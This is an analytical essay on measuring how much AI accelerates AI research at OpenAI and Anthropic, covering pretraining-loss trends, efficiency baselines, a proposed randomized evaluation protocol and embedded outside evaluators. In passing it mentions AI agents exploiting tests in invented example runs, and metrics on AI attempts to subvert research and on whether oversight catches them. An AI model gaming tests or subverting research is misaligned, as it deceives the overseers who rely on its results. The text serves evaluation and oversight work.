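A is the factor by which AI speeds up the discovery of better methods, compared with any help AI already gave in the earlier period. R covers lucky discoveries, a backlog of old ideas, good ideas becoming harder to find, and errors in measuring the pace. Because R is whatever the other factors don't account for, the equation always holds, and data on the pace of progress can't separate A from R.

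Suppose a company's pace rises from 3 to 6 doublings a year, and the contribution of larger training runs rises from 1.5 to 2 of those doublings. Methods then contribute 4 doublings instead of 1.5, or 2.67 times as many. If new staff account for a factor of 1.2 and computing power for experiments has doubled, which gives a factor of 1.37 using Greenblatt's exponents, dividing 2.67 by these two factors leaves 1.62 for A times R. If a backlog of old ideas raised R to 1.3, AI's factor, A, is 1.25. If ideas have become harder to find and R is 0.8, A is 2.

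### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Measuring the pace of AI progress requires a scale that still works as models improve, and models outgrow most benchmarks within a few years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for using pretraining loss and published the company's own record of it. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

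The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which the company kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the record, plots loss against release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Along the fitted lines, loss fell by less than 0.1 in total from 2022 to the breakpoint and by about 0.12 in the next nine months.

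The factor of seven is sensitive to the choice of fit, since two slopes and a breakpoint are estimated from just 13 models. METR now gives a range of about four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

Even the low end of that range is surprising, because steady progress should make loss fall more and more slowly. Scaling laws, which describe how loss depends on computing power, usually have the form

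L = E + B / C^α

where L is the loss, C is effective compute, and B and α are constants. E is a floor, the part of the text that no model could predict. If effective compute grows at a steady rate g (the yearly change in its natural logarithm), loss falls each year by about

v = α × g × (L − E)

As L approaches its floor, E, the same g produces a smaller v. So if the same scaling law still holds, a sevenfold rise in v means that g rose at least sevenfold.

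### Why a factor of seven is not an uplift of seven

The same formula shows how hard it is to convert a fall in loss into an amount of progress. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's test text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among four problems that Pachocki acknowledged. The table below assumes that α is 0.1 and that the distance to the floor is constant, and it tries two values for that distance.

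| Assumed distance to the floor (L − E) | Yearly growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Yearly growth since |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 23 times |
| 0.3 | 2.1 times | 180 times |

The growth rate rose about sevenfold in both rows, but recent growth is 23-fold in one and 180-fold in the other.

Larger training runs could account for much of the rise. In the first row of the table, growth in effective compute rose from 0.63 to 4.5 doublings a year. If larger runs contributed 0.3 doublings a year before the break and 2.5 after it, methods improved about six times as fast as before. If they contributed 0.1 before and 3.5 after, methods improved less than twice as fast. OpenAI's chart plots the data by date, and Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against the computing power used in training. That would largely settle how much larger runs contributed.

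#### A backlog of old ideas

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that requires no acceleration of research at all. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw argues, while its researchers kept finding better methods. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated ideas together and use computing power that it had been unable to put into larger runs. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it.

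Suppose a team discovers one unit of progress a month for 30 months, but can't use any of it for the first 24. Its models don't improve during those 24 months, then improve by five units a month over the last six, even though the research never sped up.

OpenAI's record fits this story fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On METR's fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.16 from February 2024 to November 2026. That averages 0.06 a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier rate rather than seven times. So a two-year backlog could explain much of the break but would leave some acceleration unexplained.

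Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the difference may be because OpenAI's curve was so flat before. A company whose loss had kept falling should have had less of a backlog to release, so the weaker change at Anthropic supports gw's explanation for OpenAI. But the backlog doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all. The two companies tested their models on different data, so the slopes of their curves can't be compared.

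#### The test text and the tokens

Results on OpenAI's own code may not represent progress in general. Raschka suggests that some gains in pretraining come from unexciting work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. Adding more code would lower the loss on OpenAI's code even if the model got no better at predicting other text. But private code is less likely than a public benchmark to have leaked into the training data.

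A change of tokenizer, the system that divides text into tokens, could also distort the chart. OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o in 2024, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. If each new token covers 5% more text, an equally good model has a loss per token about 5% higher. Without a correction, such a switch would hide progress in the flat part of the curve and make the later fall look like a bigger change. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact explains the curve's shape. The blog doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text.

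#### Progress that loss leaves out

Loss measures only pretraining, but developers then use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, write code and solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An estimate of progress based on loss would leave out that part of the gain.

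Loss and capability have also diverged in the opposite direction. Techkoll reports that METR found no trend break in early 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, or METR's own index. Three METR researchers have offered a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ in how well they use longer answers, and both indexes let models write as much as they need. If OpenAI's earlier models improved mainly in this skill and its recent ones mainly in pretraining, the indexes could rise steadily while loss first stalled and then fell sharply. If the hypothesis is right, the overall pace at OpenAI may have changed little in 2026, and the changes in loss mostly reflect which part of training the gains came from.

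### How efficiency gains depend on the reference method

Because loss has arbitrary units, forecasters often measure efficiency instead, meaning how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old one. The result depends on which old method they choose and how large a model they train. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that together these accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. From other papers, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested contributed less than another factor of 10, for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

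Much of the missing gain came from methods whose advantage grows with computing power. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The transformers' loss fell faster as computing power increased, so their scaling law had a larger exponent. Suppose α₁ is the old method's exponent and α₂ the new one's, and both have the same floor. The efficiency gain then grows with computing power as

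gain ∝ C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If α₂ is 1.25 times α₁, making a training run 10,000 times as large multiplies the gain by 10. A method that was 3 times as efficient as the old one when researchers invented it becomes 30 times as efficient, with no further research. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to large models and could account for a total gain of 6,930 times, most of it from the move from LSTMs to transformers.

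Over 11 years, a total gain of 22,000 times is about 2.5 times a year, while a gain of 100 times is about 1.5 times a year. This is the weak-baseline problem for a whole field, since research looks more productive when measured against an LSTM at the largest scale than when measured on a small model. A single idea also dominates the total, so a period that includes such an idea will look like an acceleration whether or not AI helped. Gains can also shrink with scale, as the optimizers' advantage did.

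Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the distortion is small if companies measure progress over short periods. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The lower figure belongs in the identity because the extra gain comes from the larger training run.

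The bias partly cancels in an uplift estimate if a company measures both periods the same way and its training runs grew at about the same rate in each. It doesn't cancel when runs stall and then grow quickly, as gw thinks happened at OpenAI. Davidson asks companies to publish the data needed for both calculations.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration depends on the same unknowns. METR had access to internal evidence, but reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't fill in most terms of the identity themselves.

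The role of training compute is clearer than that of the other terms. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This fits METR's finding, though an upper limit on the size of training runs doesn't show how fast they grew.

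Staffing's contribution to the acceleration is less clear. According to dprkay, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist proposes that reinforcement learning explains the change. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed this to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company had a single doubling, so Anthropic's may be the same effect arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also places an acceleration around the arrival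 of reasoning models. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

Reinforcement learning can't explain all of the acceleration, because Anthropic's pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. A one-time change in training should produce a steeper but straight line, while growing help from AI should make the line keep getting steeper. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2, which would favour the AI explanation, but warns that the error bars are very large and the pattern could be noise.

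### What would identify AI's share

Separating A from R requires a change in AI use that is unrelated to the other causes of progress. AI companies come close to producing such a change whenever they give staff a new internal model, give it to some teams before others, or interrupt their work.

#### The date of access

If a new model speeds up research, progress should accelerate some time after researchers start using it. dprkay guesses that better methods take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in later stages of training, and researchers also need time to learn how to use the model. Because new models arrive every few months, these delays make their effects overlap and hard to separate.

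The new model can also be a large step forward in itself. dprkay redrew METR's chart for Anthropic with a one-time jump at the arrival of the much larger Claude Mythos models, followed by a new slope. This fitted the data quite well, and the new slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. When the new slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.69. Both ratios are well below a doubling because the jump accounts for some of the gain. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone, but the data are consistent with a jump together with a smaller acceleration.

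Release dates can distort the timing further. If a company cuts the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to two over the course of a year, that year's releases cover 16 months of progress. Progress then appears to be a third faster even if the research has not sped up. Dating models by when training finished avoids this.

#### Teams that get a model at different times

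When some teams get a new model before others, the later teams show what would have happened without it. Hiring, new chips and company-wide discoveries affect both groups, so they largely cancel:

speedup = (early teams' output after / before) / (late teams' output after / before)

If the early teams' output rises by 60% and the late teams' by 25% over the same weeks, the estimated speedup is 1.6/1.25, or 1.28. This speedup is relative to the older model that the late teams still use.

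The estimate is too high for the company as a whole if managers give the model first to the teams that can use it best. Assigning the order at random solves this, but late teams still benefit from the code and findings of early ones, which makes the speedup look too small. If early teams run more experiments and take chips from late ones, the late teams slow down and the speedup looks too large. Giving each team a fixed share of computing power would prevent this. A company also has few teams, and their output is hard to measure over a few weeks.

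#### Pauses

A pause in training and a pause in AI use test different things. If a company stops its large training runs but researchers keep using their agents, the pause changes the contribution of larger runs (K) and perhaps the chips available for experiments (X), but it provides little evidence about A. Researchers may even make more progress on methods during the pause, because they can use the idle chips for experiments. The next model will then reflect several months of ideas at once.

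Removing the agents while everything else continues comes closer to measuring A, but people rearrange their work around an interruption. Suppose a team that normally finishes 10 units of work a week with AI finishes 6 in a week without it and 13 the week after. The week without AI, taken alone, gives a speedup of 10/6, or 1.67. But the team later made up three of the four missing units, so it lost only one in the end, which would imply a speedup of 10/9, or 1.11. That figure is too low if the team caught up by working overtime, or if it spent the interruption on reading and planning it would have had to do anyway.

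A longer interruption reduces the effect of postponed work but introduces other biases. Researchers who have relied on agents for a year may at first be slower than people who never had them, because they are out of practice, so the slowdown overstates what AI adds. They also keep the tools and code that AI built for them before the pause, which has the opposite effect. If the company stopped the agents because of a security incident, researchers may also be spending time on the investigation, so some of the slowdown would have happened even with the agents.

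## A protocol for credible measurement

Many errors in uplift figures come from choices people made after seeing some of the results, or from comparisons nobody ran. An AI company and an outside evaluator could avoid most of them by planning a study together. The company has the researchers, the chips and the newest models, and the evaluator has less at stake in the answer.

### Before the work starts

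The company and the evaluator begin by writing down which quantity they will measure, in this case task speedup. They also record the model version, the date, the kinds of work covered, and the formula for converting the result into researcher uplift and overall research speedup. These details make the headline less impressive, but without them readers may mistake a fourfold speedup on some tasks for a fourfold speedup of research.

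The company should also state its own estimate in writing at this point. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something similar for safety, with evaluators who work inside a company trying to verify or falsify the claims it has made. (Apollo tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers.)

Next, the two parties register the full analysis plan with a third party before they collect any data. The plan specifies the sample size, which result is the main one, how to treat unfinished tasks and what counts as cheating. This stops anyone from trying several analyses and reporting the most convenient one. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much such choices can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index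 had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A registered plan can fit the data badly, so the evaluator may add analyses later but has to label them as additions.

The evaluator then draws tasks at random from the company's research logs, such as the project tracker and the queue of planned experiments. The draw happens as soon as a task is logged, before anyone has tried it or judged whether it suits AI. This prevents researchers from holding back the tasks they would hate to do by hand, as they did in METR's second trial, and prevents the company from picking the tasks its agents do best. But a random draw includes vague and half-abandoned tasks, and somebody has to write a clear standard of success for each one.

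AI has already changed which tasks researchers do, so tasks drawn from current logs measure uplift on the new mix of work. Tasks from logs that predate agents measure uplift on the old mix, but they take more preparation. The evaluator has to restore the code as it was at the time, find researchers who didn't do the task originally, and check that the model hasn't trained on the solution.

### Five comparison arms

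The evaluator randomly assigns each task to one of five arms. The hours in this table are invented. They count all of the researcher's time, including time spent checking the AI's work.

| Arm | Average hours per task | Ratio to the full agent system | What the ratio shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice without AI | 10 | 1.6 | The speedup from AI as a whole |
| Simple search with equal computing power | 8.75 | 1.4 | What AI adds to automated trial and error |
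| Last year's AI | 8 | 1.28 | The gain from one year of progress |
| Same model, used simply | 6.9 | 1.1 | What the agent system adds to the model |
| Full agent system | 6.25 | 1 | |

Researchers in the arm without AI get the best conventional tools, including automatic tuning programs and good test suites. In the simple-search arm, a researcher chooses which settings to vary, and random search or a tuner such as TPE chooses the values to try. This arm gets extra processor time in place of the agents' tokens, and it works only for tasks that a program can score. "Used simply" means the researcher prompts the model directly or runs it in a basic loop.

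Other pairs of arms are also worth comparing. Dividing 10 by 8.75 gives 1.14, the gain from a search that needs no language model. Dividing 10 by 6.9 gives 1.45, so most of the speedup of 1.6 comes from the model rather than the system around it.

Each extra arm is expensive. If log times have a standard deviation of 0.7, detecting a 1.6-fold speedup takes about 36 tasks per arm, according to the sample-size formula for noisy comparisons. Five arms then need 180 tasks and about 1,440 researcher hours, or roughly $215,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial. If the company needs the work done anyway, it loses only the hours that the full system would have saved, about 310 in total.

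Detecting smaller differences takes many more tasks. Measuring the gain over last year's AI would take about 130 per arm, and measuring what the agent system adds would take about 860. Letting the agents work alone on automatically scored tasks is a cheaper way to measure what the agent system adds, because each repeat uses only tokens and processor time. A company that can run only two arms should keep the full system and the arm without AI, because only that pair directly gives the speedup over no AI.

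### Budgets, grading and larger tests

Every arm gets the same amount of money per task for processor time and tokens combined, and the same number of hours to prepare tools and prompts on practice tasks, to prevent unequal tuning. OpenAI notes in its advice on third-party evaluations that performance depends on the setup around a model as well as on the model. People who use the agents every day should therefore prepare the agent arm, and experts in conventional tools should prepare the arm without AI. Any single budget will suit some arms better than others. Testing two budgets would show whether that matters, but it would nearly double the cost.

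Two researchers from other teams grade each result without knowing which arm it came from. If a result falls short of the written standard, it goes back for repair and the extra hours count toward the task's time. Grading is needed because part of the speedup might come from worse work, and it is blind because graders might mark work down if they knew AI wrote it. The evaluator removes obvious clues, such as comments that name a model, but graders may still recognize an agent's style. They should therefore also guess the arm, and the evaluator should report how often they were right. If each grader spends an hour per task, grading adds 360 hours. The evaluator also checks every arm for results that exploited the tests.

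By this time, the agents' prompts and tools may fit the study's tasks better than they fit other work. The evaluator therefore freezes the whole setup, draws new tasks from later log entries and repeats the main comparison. If the tasks produced new training methods, the company also tests a random sample from each arm on a larger model. Testing only the best methods would favour those that scored well by chance, and testing only the AI's would leave nothing to compare them with. Large training runs are probably the most expensive part of the study. A handful could show that most gains disappear at scale, but they couldn't measure a small reduction in those gains.

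The two parties set the publication date before they see any results. They publish the registered plan, the results of every arm and the number of discarded runs. They also publish as many of the items on the checklist for architecture search as they can, such as code and seeds. This prevents selective reporting, but the company can no longer hide a disappointing result, and competitors learn how fast its research is moving. If tasks or code contain trade secrets, the evaluator can keep them private and publish only the times and grades.

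### A claim that shrinks

In this invented example, a company announces that AI makes its researchers four times as fast on a set of tasks.

| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's claim | 16 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Experts get equally good conventional tools | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Repeat on fresh tasks | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Count review time and discard invalid runs | 10 | 6.25 | 1.6 |

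The experts needed 16 hours because they worked with slow test programs and tuned settings by hand. With better tools, they need 10. The developers had adjusted the agents' prompts on the original tasks, so the agents need more help on fresh ones. Review then adds 0.75 hours per task. One run in 20 exploited a test, so a researcher has to redo that task by hand. This takes 10 hours, which adds an average of 0.5 hours per task.

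If AI affects half of working time, a task speedup of 1.6 gives a researcher uplift of 1.6^0.5, or 1.26. Greenblatt's exponent for research labour then gives an overall research speedup of 1.26^0.55, or 1.14. The original task speedup of 4.0 would have given 1.46 by the same conversion. A milestone five years away would arrive about 7 months sooner under the corrected estimate, compared with about 19 months sooner under the uncorrected one.

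### An estimate that grows

Corrections can also raise the estimated speedup. In another hypothetical study, developers choose which tasks to submit and use an older model through a basic chat window.

| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that developers submitted | 90 | 75 | 1.2 |
| Add the tasks they withheld | 120 | 85 | 1.4 |
| Give them better tools and time to practise | 120 | 68 | 1.8 |
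| Replace the outdated model | 120 | 50 | 2.4 |

With the same conversions, researcher uplift rises from 1.10 to 1.55 and overall research speedup from 1.05 to 1.27. The time saved on a five-year milestone rises from about 3 months to 13. The later figures may still be too low, because a newer model may help with work that the old one couldn't do. If the share of working time that AI affects rises from 50% to 70%, the overall speedup is 1.40.

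The evaluator has to measure each of these corrections, just like the ones that lower a figure. For the withheld tasks, the evaluator might pay developers more to do a random sample of them under both conditions. Replacing the model also changes the date the estimate applies to. The 1.8 is still correct for the older model, so the study should report both figures.

One study can need corrections in both directions. If the developers in this example had left out review time and invalid runs, and counting these added 25% to their hours with AI, as in the first example, the 2.4 would fall to 1.9. An evaluator who looks only for errors that inflate uplift, or only for errors that understate it, will get a biased answer even if every correction is accurate.

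### Fourteen metrics to track between trials

Companies also need measures that are cheaper than a trial and that they can track continuously. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics and rate how feasible each one is. The middle column below is based on their descriptions of where the data would come from.

| Metric | Who could collect it | Feasibility |
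|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Outsiders | High |
| Trials comparing AI, people, and people with AI | Outsiders | Moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Outsiders | High |
| Fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Outsiders in part | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Outsiders in part | Moderate to high |
| Division of computing power among activities | Outsiders in part | Moderate to high |
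| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Company | High |
| Researchers' use of time | Company | Moderate |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Company | High |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Company | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Company | Low to moderate |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Company | Low to moderate |
| Tests of whether oversight catches such attempts | Company | Low to moderate |
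| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Company | Moderate to high |

Several of these metrics would fill gaps in existing estimates of uplift. Kwa had to guess what share of their time Anthropic's researchers spent coding, which time-tracking software could measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that an AI system could sort the activity on researchers' screens into categories, though that raises privacy concerns. Data on headcount and the division of computing power would help separate AI's contribution to faster progress from the effects of hiring and new chips. Defect records would show how much of the time saved writing code is later lost fixing it.

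Other metrics are weak evidence of uplift. Computing's share of spending could rise because AI has replaced researchers, but also because chips became more expensive or training runs grew. Six of the 14 metrics mainly concern how well people can oversee AI research rather than how fast it goes.

Staff surveys are among the easiest metrics to collect, but they can be weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, for reasons including its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions.

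Chan and colleagues also warn that most of the metrics lag behind events. AI could take over nearly all research tasks while one human task still limits the pace. If AI then took over that task, progress could speed up sharply even though the metrics would barely change.

### Who could check

Evaluators have already worked with AI companies' confidential data. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and could disclose non-public information only with the companies' approval.

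Anthropic has since gone further by giving a METR team "employee-like access", which it announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

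A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce as outside assessors. Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published a fuller list of terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
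|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments, including the pace of AI research | Whether models try to subvert control or alignment | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
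| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Of these arrangements, only METR's at Anthropic has produced a measurement of how fast research is moving. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 1,100 hours of work, probably enough to supervise a trial like the one above but not to repeat it for every new model. The METR staff took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

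The publication terms matter as much as the access. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to remove information that could speed up competitors. But METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, though they can't check METR's reasoning.

The terms of Transluce's access to OpenAI would be a serious obstacle for an uplift study, because OpenAI's researchers often use unreleased models and Transluce can't publish results on those. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot programme but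 argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR's position at Anthropic is too weak, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke its authority at will, and METR isn't independent. As evidence, Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. With a registered plan and blind grading, readers would have to trust the evaluator less, and a second evaluator without such ties could draw the tasks and rerun the analysis. These measures wouldn't stop a company from ending the arrangement, but a contract could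 set a minimum term and let the evaluator say publicly if the company cut it short.

### When nobody will work without AI

It may soon be impossible to recruit participants for the group that works without AI. Developers in METR's research were already refusing to do so in late 2025, and shorter trials or higher pay will probably only delay the problem. Companies could prepare now by timing researchers without AI on a few hundred tasks, then sealing the tasks, code and results. Later studies could test each new model on a random subset of the sealed tasks, so nobody would have to give up AI again.

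The reserve would become less useful as research changes and as solutions leak into training data. Companies could check its results against a chain of comparisons between each year's AI and the previous year's, because the two methods should roughly agree on tasks of the same kind. For work that people can't do at all without AI, task speedup has no finite value. Researchers should report the share of such work separately and assess what it is worth.

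### Results that expire

Study results also go out of date quickly. METR's second developer trial took six months from start to publication, long enough for newer models to appear. A large one-off trial of AI research could take even longer.

A permanent trial would be faster. Suppose a company's researchers start 800 tasks a week and the evaluator randomly assigns 2% of them to the arm without AI. That gives 16 comparison tasks a week, so the study would have 36 in a little over two weeks. At the invented times above, doing those 36 tasks without AI would take 135 extra hours. When a new model arrives, only the agent arm has to change, while the task draw, graders and analysis code stay the same. Researchers would need some time to get used to each new model, so the first results after a change would understate the speedup. Confirming gains on larger models would still take months, but the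 company could publish the task speedup first and add those results later.

Outside assessors can also publish quickly. METR published its assessment of Anthropic one week after its staff finished work there, although the assessment was not a randomized trial.

### Companies with a stake in the result

Toner and colleagues note that companies have reasons to share information selectively to attract investment, which may lead them to favor high figures. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company can emphasize different figures to different audiences, so these pressures don't cancel out.

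Wording alone can mislead when a result is close to a threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic's public report of August 2026 would have been more informative if it had described the speedup as roughly two instead of less than two. Registering the main result and requiring an interval with it would leave less room for such choices of wording.

Outsiders should control the random draw, the grading and the publication date, but they can't control how hard participants work. Participants know what is at stake, may own shares in the company, and can see which arm they are in. The evaluator can compare participants' pace in each arm with their pace on similar tasks before the study, which would reveal a large change in effort but not a small one.

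Governments could require companies to report, but Toner and colleagues caution that strict rules might make companies more guarded by giving lawyers more say over disclosures. Some CSET workshop participants who had worked in government praised the information that companies already share informally. Companies could give governments detailed figures in confidence and the public a more general report. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could combine the most sensitive metrics into industry-wide totals. These would protect trade secrets but would also hide a single company moving much faster than the rest.
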